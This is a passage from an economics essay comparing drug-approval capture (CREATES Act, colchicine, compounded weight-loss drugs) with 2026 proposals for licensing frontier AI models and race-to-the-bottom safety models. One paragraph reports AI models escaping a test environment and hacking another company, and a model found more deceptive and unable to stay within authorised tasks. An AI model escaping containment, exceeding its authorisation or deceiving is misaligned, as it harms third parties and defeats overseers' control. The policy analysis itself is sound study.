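The CREATES Act, passed in December 2019, has the FDA check the safety claim. For drugs under these programmes, a generic maker must show the FDA that its tests will protect people about as well as the brand's safety programme does. The FDA has 120 days to decide. If it agrees, the brand maker has 31 days to supply the samples. Supplying them does not breach the programme (Covington, *CREATES Act Becomes Law*, 2020). If the brand maker refuses without a legitimate reason, a court can make it pay as much as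 its revenue from the drug during the delay. The Act also lets generic makers propose their own safety programmes from the start.

Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the FDA had issued 60 authorisations and denied only two requests. If brand makers had refused samples mostly because the proposed tests were unsafe, the FDA would probably have denied more. But applicants now know what they have to show, so the tests they propose may be safer than those for which brand makers used to refuse samples.

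People in the generic industry told the Washington Center for Equitable Growth that refusals to supply drugs had almost disappeared. The group had promoted the CREATES Act, so its account needs independent support. Some comes from John Cox, a lawyer who considers the Act unfair to brand makers but accepts that it has stopped bad behaviour. In *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics* (2024), he counted only two lawsuits citing the Act. Teva dropped one of them after Amicus Therapeutics agreed to supply its drug Galafold, according to Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva’s Drug Supply Request Reflects Power Of CREATES Act*.

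Cox also points out that there is little data on how companies use the Act. Generic makers decide how much of a drug they need, and he thinks brand makers may give in to unreasonable requests because a lawsuit could cost them so much. Congress may therefore have reduced abuse by brand makers but enabled some by generic makers. Still, an oversized order does much less harm to a brand maker than a missing sample does to patients waiting for a cheaper drug.

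### Colchicine and other old drugs

Doctors have treated gout with colchicine for centuries. Several American companies sold it as a cheap tablet without FDA approval, because it was on the market before modern approval rules. In 2006 the FDA began its Unapproved Drugs Initiative, which pressed makers of such drugs to prove the drugs were safe and effective or stop selling them.

In URL Pharma's main trial of colchicine, on 184 patients having gout attacks, a low dose worked about as well as the traditional high dose and caused much less diarrhoea. The FDA approved the company's version, Colcrys, in 2009 and gave it three years of exclusivity for gout attacks and seven for a rare inherited fever. URL Pharma sued competitors selling unapproved versions, and in 2010 the FDA ordered them to stop making their tablets.

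The price of colchicine rose from 9 cents to $4.85 a tablet, Aaron Kesselheim and Daniel Solomon reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010. They calculated that state Medicaid programmes, which had spent about $1 million on the drug in 2007, might have to spend up to $50 million more a year. In 2012 the Japanese company Takeda bought URL Pharma for $800 million plus later payments. URL Pharma earned most of its revenue from Colcrys, its brand of colchicine, so its owners collected much of the expected gain in advance, as in Tullock's account.

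By 2007 the FDA knew of 169 deaths linked to colchicine tablets, 117 of them in people taking ordinary doses. About half of those 117 were also taking clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can raise colchicine to poisonous levels in the body. Doctors needed a warning about this interaction and advice that the lower dose worked, but every manufacturer could have printed both on its labels. Removing the other tablets would have made patients safer only if those tablets were badly made or their makers would not change the labels.

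URL Pharma deserved some reward for its trial, because without a reward no company would have paid for research that its competitors could use for free. But the reward was far out of proportion to the work. A public grant could have paid for a 184-patient trial at a small fraction of the extra amount buyers paid for the drug.

Colchicine was an extreme case. A 2017 study by Ravi Gupta and colleagues in the *Journal of Managed Care & Specialty Pharmacy* examined 34 drugs covered by the initiative between 2006 and 2015. Among the 26 with price data, the median price increase was 37% from the two years before the FDA acted or approved a version to the two years after. The number of drugs in shortage rose from 17 to 25. Nearly 90% of the drugs that gained approval relied on published literature or comparison tests, without new clinical trials, so buyers often paid more without getting much new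 evidence about the drugs. However, the study had no control group, and prices and shortages of other old drugs were also rising in those years.

The health department ended the initiative in November 2020, citing higher prices and shortages, and restored it six months later under a new president. The FDA had already shown that it could approve one version of a drug without removing the others. In 2011 K-V Pharmaceutical won approval for Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, and priced it at $1,500 a dose, though pharmacies had been making the same drug for about $15. The FDA said it did not intend to act against those pharmacies unless their products were unsafe or substandard, and K-V soon cut its list price by more than half. In 2023 the FDA withdrew approval of Makena because a larger trial had found that it didn't work.

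### Copies of weight-loss drugs

The dispute over copies of semaglutide and tirzepatide is harder to judge, because patients had good reason both to want the copies and to distrust them. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic and Wegovy, and Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide as Mounjaro and Zepbound. The FDA listed both drugs as in shortage from 2022. American law lets pharmacies "compound", or make up, medicines for individual patients, but generally bars them from mass-producing copies of an approved drug unless it is in shortage. While the shortage lasted, pharmacies sold copies for perhaps $200 to $300 a month, compared with list prices of more than $1,000 for the approved weight-loss versions. Novo Nordisk later estimated that about a million Americans were using copies.

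The FDA had not reviewed the copies for safety, effectiveness or quality. Some pharmacies used salts of semaglutide, which are different ingredients from the approved one. Many sold vials holding several doses, and the FDA warned in 2024 that some patients had injected five to twenty times the intended amount. By the end of July 2025, it had received 605 reports of harm involving compounded semaglutide and 545 involving compounded tirzepatide. The true numbers were probably higher because most pharmacies do not have to report such cases. But a report doesn't prove that the copy caused the harm, and the approved drugs also make many people sick. We would need comparable rates for both to know how much riskier the copies were.

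To get the copies off the market, the makers of the approved drugs sued sellers, and in October 2024 Novo Nordisk asked the FDA to classify semaglutide as too difficult to compound. That classification would have banned copies even in a future shortage, when some patients would have had no approved drug. Such a ban would make sense if using a copy were worse than going untreated, which is a much stronger claim than that the approved drug is better.

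The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in October 2024, reconsidered after compounders sued, and confirmed its decision in December. It declared the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. It gave pharmacies about sixty days to stop making copies and larger compounding facilities about ninety. Compounders objected that the agency had relied heavily on the manufacturers' supply figures while patients still struggled to fill prescriptions. A federal judge in Texas refused to block either decision.

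Once the approved drugs were available, the main argument for the copies was price. Here the makers' high profits were partly a reward for innovation, since they had developed the drugs and held the patents. Competition from the copies may still have helped buyers. In August 2024 Lilly began selling vials of Zepbound directly to patients from $399 a month, although it also had reason to lower the price because insurers refused to pay for weight-loss drugs.

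Some companies kept selling copies by calling them personalised, for example because they had changed the dose or added a vitamin. In February 2026 the telehealth company Hims & Hers announced a compounded semaglutide pill at $49 for the first month. The FDA threatened action the next day, and the company withdrew the pill within the week. Novo Nordisk sued over its patents, and it also had a serious scientific objection. The stomach destroys most semaglutide, so Novo's own pill contains an ingredient that helps the body absorb it, and Hims had published no trial showing that its version worked.

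### When objections are easiest to abuse

A regulator cannot tell from an incumbent's commercial motive whether its safety claim is true. The oxycodone impurities, the colchicine deaths and the overdoses of compounded semaglutide were all real. A more useful question is what an incumbent gains from an objection that turns out to be wrong. It gains most when objecting costs little, when an objection automatically halts approval until someone answers it, and when the entrant needs something the incumbent controls.

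In the subscription example, a month's delay to the fourth developer is worth $6.75 million to each incumbent. If an objection costs $500,000 to prepare and has a one-in-ten chance of delaying approval by a month, the expected gain is $675,000, so objecting is profitable even if the incumbent is sure to lose the argument. If every objection stopped the review for a month, the incumbent would gain more than thirteen times what it spent.

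A high filing fee would first deter the wrong people, such as a university researcher who finds a dangerous flaw, gains nothing from the delay and may not have $500,000. It would be better to keep reviewing the model while someone examines the objection, and to stop only if the evidence points to a serious danger. The 2007 law required the FDA to do roughly this, but the same-day approvals suggest that an agency may wait anyway, perhaps because it fears approving a product and then soon learning that the critic was right. Whoever runs an AI review could have the same fear, with better reason if the possible harm is catastrophic.

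A safety objection can be true but single out one product for a flaw that others share. When a competitor's report led officials to act against Fable 5, Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. A certifier could check this kind of claim by running the same test on the models it has already approved. If those models also fail, the objection is a reason to examine all of them, including the objector's.

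Drug makers had the most power when they controlled the samples that generic makers needed for testing, because the FDA had nothing to review until those tests were finished. AI developers do not normally need a competitor's model to test their own. They would if the law let an entrant qualify by showing that its model was no more dangerous than an approved one, because the entrant would have to run the same tests on both. The approved developer could then refuse access by claiming that dangerous-capability tests breach its terms of use. Generic makers needed an Act of Congress to overcome a similar refusal, but an AI certifier could avoid the problem by keeping approved models' test results and comparing the entrant's model with those.

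## What AI companies have asked for, tested against the rent explanation

No AI developer yet holds an approval that a shortage of reviews could make valuable. But between June and August 2026, most large developers explained how they wanted governments to regulate frontier models. We can compare their proposals with what a company hoping to profit from scarce approvals would want.

### What each company proposed

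OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in early June, proposes a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants the requirement to begin only when CAISI has enough expertise and capacity to do the evaluations.

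Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* about a week later. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would need an independent evaluator to examine its models and publish a review of its risk reports. An agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

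According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency that can, from its first day, block a release. The company's framework is more tentative. Anthropic wants some way to "block or deter" dangerous models and lists options, one of which would make the agency go to court. Amodei was firmer in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to stop or reverse the release of any model that failed safety tests. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. Days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

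In late June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The industry would fund it and a federal agency would supervise it, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. At first, developers would only vouch that they had followed their own published safety rules. An auditor would check this once a year and report confidentially to the FARO. Testing models against common standards would come later.

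*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, went further than Google's paper. Under this plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to thirty days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. Hassabis hoped the proposed watchdog would be operating by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

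In 2023 Microsoft asked for a new regulator that would license both the most capable models and the data centres that train them, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft's recent statements are less definite. In July 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's idea, and the company also organised an industry letter defending open-weight models.

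Meta rejects review before release. In an August essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. He argued that America could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. Meta's independent board will approve the company's safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wants other developers to set up similar boards.

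Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer that releases some open-weight models, is one of the competitors pushing back against the leaders' calls for regulation. It has signed the open-weights letter, and its co-founder Nick Frosst wrote that AI is "just another piece of tech oligarchy control" unless the people who use it control it, as quoted in BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*.

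| Proposal | Is approval a condition of sale? | Who pays for reviews? | Who sets the threshold? | What happens to open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No. Evaluation is compulsory, but CAISI cannot block a model | Taxpayers fund CAISI; developers hire auditors | Policymakers, with no figure proposed | Incident reporting assumes that the developer still controls the model |
| Anthropic | Not routinely, but an agency might be able to block a model | Government or a common industry fund | The law, with a yearly review by an agency | Same testing as closed models, if capable enough |
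| Google | Not at first | Industry | 10²⁶ operations to begin with, then a test from NIST or the FARO | Any developer of a frontier model becomes a member |
| Hassabis | Yes, after a voluntary stage | Mostly industry | The new standards body | Same testing as closed models |
| Microsoft (2023) | Yes | No detailed plan | No settled figure | Tension between openness and security unresolved |
| Meta | No | Companies lend staff to the government | Each company, with an independent board | Meta releases some of its own |
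| Open-weights letter | No position | Public investment in shared evaluation tools | No position | No ban and no "premature restrictions" |

### Requests that would make approvals less scarce

OpenAI's proposed deadline is the clearest evidence that it doesn't want scarcity. In the subscription example, keeping a fourth developer out is worth $81 million a year to each incumbent. If the law let the fourth developer release its model after a month in the queue, the delay would be worth at most $6.75 million to each incumbent.

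OpenAI may have had a different selfish reason for wanting a deadline, since its own models would also go on sale unreviewed. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. The deadline is therefore good evidence that OpenAI isn't trying to create a queue, but little evidence of how strict a review it wants.

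Several developers also want more reviewers. OpenAI asked Congress to make CAISI permanent, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and allow it to give grants to new assessment organisations. Anthropic wants public or pooled industry money for evaluators, including new ones. Asking for taxpayers' money costs a company almost nothing, so the offers by Google and Hassabis to have the industry pay are stronger evidence that developers want more reviewers. The history of drug approval would also lead us to expect such offers from companies that need a review for each new product.

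How the industry divides the cost of oversight could matter as much as the total, because an equal charge for every developer would burden the smallest most. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. No single developer could then threaten to withdraw its share of the budget.

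Exemptions for smaller companies are also evidence against a plan to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic's own framework sets a revenue threshold of $500 million, and by August the company was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, 130 times that amount. Amodei had said earlier that Anthropic supported a similar $500 million exemption in California's SB 53, a law on safety disclosures, to protect start-ups.

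But an exemption protects a company only while it stays small. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth, because a start-up would have to pay for them once it reached the frontier. Until then, it poses little threat to the leaders. Whether the cost keeps it out depends on where the threshold is and who pays, and OpenAI specified neither.

The financial cost might be small. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford a $10 million audit. A shortage of evaluators would be a much bigger problem, as it would under the draft Great American AI Act. Anthropic's framework gives developers six months after the law passes to engage an evaluator, but sets no such period for a company that crosses the threshold later. One option in the framework would let an agency prohibit new releases until a developer had completed its required evaluations. Without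 a deadline like OpenAI's, a newcomer with a safe model could be unable to release it while waiting for an evaluator. Governments could reduce this risk by granting Anthropic's requests for more evaluators, but only if they did so before the requirement took effect.

Hassabis's plan carries a similar risk in its compulsory stage. Models would have to pass the standards body's tests, and he does not say what would happen if the body had not finished testing after thirty days. He also suggests updating the tests, perhaps every quarter. A model approved in March could then stay on sale while a competitor's model faced harder tests in April, unless the body retested the older one.

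### Industry seats on the rule-making body

The FINRA idea gathered support quickly. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful", and that even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing in July.

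An industry-funded body would have advantages over a government agency. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The industry-funded body could pay that much and hire more reviewers. A president would also find it harder to dismiss its board than the head of an agency, which matters after the government's treatment of Fable 5.

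The disadvantage is that approved developers would help write the rules for their future competitors. Google wants a board of independent directors and industry representatives. The precedents it lists are unlikely to reassure newcomers, because they include state bar associations and the American Medical Association, which asked Congress in 1997 to fund fewer training places for doctors.

Thomas favours self-regulation but recognises this problem. Membership would determine who paid the costs of compliance and who voted on the rules, so incumbents would want to set the membership threshold to suit themselves. He would leave that decision to the government supervisor. Hassabis would leave it to the standards body, and Google would let either NIST or the FARO write the eventual test. Thomas would also have developers elect their representatives instead of giving each company a seat, and independent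 members would outnumber those representatives by two or three. FINRA's board has twelve public members and ten from the industry.

Even with these safeguards, some sellers would have no vote. Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to follow the rules without helping to write them, and companies that deploy open-weight models would answer to the supervisor instead. He has a good reason for excluding foreign companies, since Congress would hardly let a Chinese developer test the hacking abilities of American models. But competition from open-weight and foreign models does the most to limit what approved American developers can charge. Hassabis would at least put open-source representatives on the board.

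FINRA's critics mostly say it is too lenient. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year, while an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, cited by Kahn, found at least thirteen that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms involved in securities disputes, so it may be inclined to find fault, but a former FINRA enforcement chief has also said that the fines are too low. Leniency towards everyone would defeat the purpose of an AI safety review, but it would not create a scarcity rent, which would come from being lenient with members and slow to approve applicants.

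Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to the way companies pay for their own credit ratings, which damaged public trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. They warn that a public majority on the board may not be enough, because its members' interests can change. They propose that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards, while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. This would let the industry finance much of the capacity without giving it influence over what counts as safe.

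### Permission to slow down together

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers that wanted to slow AI progress together might need an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to produce less or hold back new products. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. Amodei made a similar appeal in September.

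*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The subscription example shows why Hanley and Rao might be suspicious. If an exemption let three developers agree on how many subscriptions to sell, they could raise the price from $55 to $70 and each earn $75 million more a year.

Three developers could profit from a joint pause even without discussing prices. If each normally spent $90 million a year on training a new model, a one-year pause would save them $270 million in total, and none would fall behind the others. Customers would go a year without a better model. A fourth developer could use the time to catch up, so the three would want the pause to apply to it too. But a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe would also have to include the fourth developer, because its model could be just as dangerous.

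The request fits both explanations, so we would learn more from its terms than from the fact that companies made it. A developer worried only about danger should accept an exemption that excludes prices and sales, requires a government official to be present, and sets out in advance the conditions for ending the pause. Thomas would limit the exemption to safety coordination under a government supervisor. If companies insisted on anything broader, Hanley and Rao's suspicion would be more plausible.

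### The open-weights letter

In July Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and some officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese models. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the government not to ban open weights. They argued that open-weight models let more companies compete and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They also acknowledged that nobody can recall a model's weights after release.

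Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mistral were among the first signatories of the open-weights letter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft's cloud resells models from companies that do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that these three would gain most from a crackdown.

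Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 2 August there were 235 signatories, including Amazon but still not Anthropic. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thought OpenAI and Google had reconsidered because coverage had come to focus on their absence.

Their signatures are weak evidence that they welcome open-weight competition. The letter does not commit anyone to release a model, and a signatory could still support compulsory testing. The first signatories also had commercial motives. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggested that Meta had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic and needed a way to stand out.

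On 27 July Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wanted to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop competitors from industrial-scale training on closed models' answers, and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He was particularly worried about biology, where an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly and a defence might take years.

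Masnick's headline goes too far in accusing Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good, but the same test can affect open-weight and closed developers differently. A closed developer can monitor its users and add safeguards after release. An open-weight developer can do neither once people have downloaded the model, and those people can remove the safeguards that came with it. If the test measured whether safeguards would hold, a closed model might pass where an equally capable open one failed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

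If the standard itself kept an open model off the market, hiring more reviewers would not remove the barrier. The barrier would be justified if the model gave attackers something new. If they could already download an equally dangerous model, it would mainly protect closed developers from competition.

Anthropic's two statements also differ on whom the tests should cover. Its June framework would exempt an open-weight developer with low revenue and a modest research budget, however capable its model. The July statement would include any capable enough model. The later position makes more sense for safety, because a small company's model can be dangerous, but it would also bring more of Anthropic's competitors under the rules. Anthropic anticipated part of this change in June, when it suggested that a capability test might eventually be needed alongside the measure of computing power.

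### The capture charge and the companies' replies

Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and repeated the charge in August 2026. Sacks also warned that a new agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). Writing from the left in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump foolish for thinking that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf has argued more generally in *AI & Society* that AI safety regulation is vulnerable to capture.

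The most convincing version of the charge is that rules could become steadily more favourable to incumbents even if no one was dishonest, including the executives who asked for them. Regulators need people who understand frontier models, and most such people work or have worked for the developers. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of its most important measurements with those companies. Khan argues that this could give the industry more lasting influence than the law itself, because whoever defines a dangerous capability determines which models the law restricts. The feared catastrophe has also never happened, so it is hard to show that an extra test is unnecessary. Officials would also be cautious, like the regulator in Carpenter's model, to protect their reputations.

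Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The thresholds in its framework support this claim, at least for companies well behind the frontier. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules. The example is a fair answer to the idea that regulation always destroys competition, but it doesn't address Sacks's warning about queues, since restaurants can compete under strict rules as long as inspectors are available when they want to open.

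The companies' disagreements are also evidence against a simple account of industry capture. Axios observed that a company's business helps predict its view of open-weight models. But OpenAI and Anthropic both earn their money mainly from closed models, and they disagree about whether a government should be able to block a release. Of the two, only OpenAI signed the open-weights letter. Companies with similar commercial interests can evidently hold different beliefs, or at least make different guesses about what would be profitable.

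OpenAI's record also complicates the rent explanation. It lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required outside audits and incident reports. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* points out that OpenAI has since proposed similar measures itself. Critics can fairly ask why it fought such measures when they were about to become law. But if large developers always wanted rules that burden their rivals, OpenAI would be expected to have supported the bill. It may have objected to a state regulating AI, or changed its mind as models became more dangerous.

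### Delays the companies imposed on themselves

Some developers have delayed their own training or releases, which is harder to dismiss as rent-seeking than a policy paper. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. In September it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

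A company that delays alone helps its competitors. In the subscription example, a fourth developer that held back its model for six weeks would forgo about $17 million in profit before certification costs, and each of the other three would gain about $9 million. A developer interested only in scarcity rent would want its rivals to wait and would not volunteer to be the first to delay.

Still, the delays may have hurt these companies less than it seems. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, which would have put off business customers as well as safety researchers. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic had just released what one independent tester ranked as the best model available, so waiting would hurt it less than it would a company in third place. Both companies were also trying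 to persuade governments and investors that they were responsible.

These decisions are reasonable evidence that safety concerns affect what the companies do. They are weaker evidence about the companies' views on review capacity, because an executive could sincerely delay a dangerous model and still be pleased when a competitor's safe model is held up waiting for review.

### Why lobbying is weak evidence of motive

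No study has yet shown certified AI companies blocking extra review capacity. No study could have shown this in the United States, because no law there requires frontier developers to get certified. The lack of evidence is therefore no reason to think that AI companies would behave better than dentists or drug makers.

The companies that made the 2026 proposals also don't yet know where they would be in a queue. A developer may ask for a deadline because it fears being fourth in line, then want the deadline less once it has its own approval and a rival is waiting. Published proposals may differ from what lobbyists request in private, and a company can publicly support a larger CAISI budget without trying to get Congress to pass it.

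These requests may be most useful as a record to check the companies against once they hold approvals. OpenAI has committed in writing to automatic release when a reviewer misses the deadline, and Anthropic to more funding for evaluators.

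## The safety case for high barriers to deployment

A company can profit from a rule that the public needs, so the motives of AI developers are not enough to decide how hard it should be to sell a frontier model. Four arguments favour high barriers. A model may do more harm to strangers than its developer could ever pay for. Extra competitors may make every developer less careful. A developer that earns a rent risks losing it by being careless. And the studies that find little benefit from licensing mostly concern trades in which nobody can cause a disaster. All four arguments have some force, but some support only a strict standard, while others would also justify having fewer developers.

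### Harm that no developer could pay for

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have good reason to take every precaution that was worth its cost. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) listed four factors that determine whether a society should rely on such liability or on safety rules: who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether its victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

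For AI, the weak point is the developer's ability to pay. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion is about to release a model with a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Another $400 million of safety work would halve that chance, preventing $1 billion of expected damage. But the developer can't lose more than $20 billion, so the work would save it only $200 million in expected payments. If victims had only a 50% chance of tracing the damage to its model, the saving would be $100 million. A developer that cared only about profit would skip the work.

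Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that firms as well as individuals can be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (2005) added that such parties also take up dangerous activities too often, and considered requiring them to hold a minimum amount of assets. For AI, that requirement would itself be a barrier to entry, one that would keep out a start-up with a safe model and let in a rich company with a dangerous one. Even that company could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions.

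The best objection to high barriers is that regulators know less about the danger than the companies do. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) assumes that a company facing only lawsuits chooses its spending on precautions, x, to minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where p(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm, and y is what the company owns. Society would want it to minimise x + p(x) × h, which is the same only if victims always sue and the company can pay in full. A regulator can order more precautions, but it doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it orders the amount that suits the average company. Companies with fairly harmless products then spend too much on safety, and the most dangerous companies spend too little.

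Shavell found that it is often best to use both regulation and lawsuits, because the threat of being sued makes the more dangerous companies do more than the rules require. But lawsuits add nothing if a company's assets are tiny compared with the harm, or if victims are very unlikely to sue. That suggests a moderate standard backed by lawsuits for ordinary damage, such as losses from bad financial advice. For abilities that could kill many people, safety has to depend almost entirely on the standard, even though the regulator will sometimes set it wrongly.

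Making a developer pay for all the harm its model causes could also discourage release too much, because customers gain more from a new model than they pay for it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) calculated that a single seller has the right incentive to release a model when its share of any harm equals its share of the benefit. In the subscription example, a lone developer would collect two thirds of the benefit, so it should pay for two thirds of the harm. The developer worth $20 billion could pay for only a fifth of the harm, so it would be much too eager to release.

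Waiting for harm before acting is also risky. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the US government created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and that Congress reformed financial regulation only after the Great Recession had done most of its damage. They argue that such a response could come too late if people could no longer control an AI system. They favour approval before release, but worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI.

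This argument holds however many developers there are, because a company that can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, even if it has no competitors.

### More competitors and less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

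In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a competitor does, and 0 if there is a disaster. They call e "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it minds a competitor's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all choose the same safety level s, which is the winner's chance of avoiding disaster, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a competitor is worth s × e to it on average. But if it wins, it is ε more likely to cause a disaster, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each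 team is less likely to win, and so expects to lose less by cutting safety.

The table applies the model's formulas with e set to 0.5. A reckless team can make up for almost any lack of capability when μ is 1, but capability matters much more when μ is 5.

| Whose capability each team knows | μ | Chance of disaster, three teams | Chance of disaster, four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 | 33% | 50% |
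| Only its own | 1 | 63% | 68% |
| Everybody's | 1 | 53% | 61% |
| Nobody's | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 5 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 5 | 14% | 18% |

Adding a fourth team to a three-team race usually makes disaster more likely. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, where a fourth team makes disaster slightly less likely. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against three competitors than against two. AI developers publish test results and use each other's models, so their situation is probably closest to the one where every team knows every other team's capability.

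Enmity (e) can matter more than the number of teams. In the first row, doubling e to 1 would raise the chance of disaster with three teams from 33% to 67%, while adding a fourth team would raise it only to 50%. Enmity is high when the first team to succeed takes everything. In today's AI market, several developers sell models at the same time and the lead changes every few months, so losing one round matters less. But the model leaves out a danger that each new developer adds, because any developer in the real market can cause a disaster, not only the winner.

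Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise found that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. With enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects the result to be harmful on balance. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of them work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Developers in that position would want common rules for reasons unrelated to scarcity rents.

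Competition can also improve safety when customers suffer from a product's failures and can switch to a competitor. Tsoy found that companies competing to sell products built on the same AI model usually invest more in safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit, because having fewer accidents helps each company win customers from the others. But Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophes, so it does not refute the racing argument where the danger is greatest.

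### Fewer racers or a common rule

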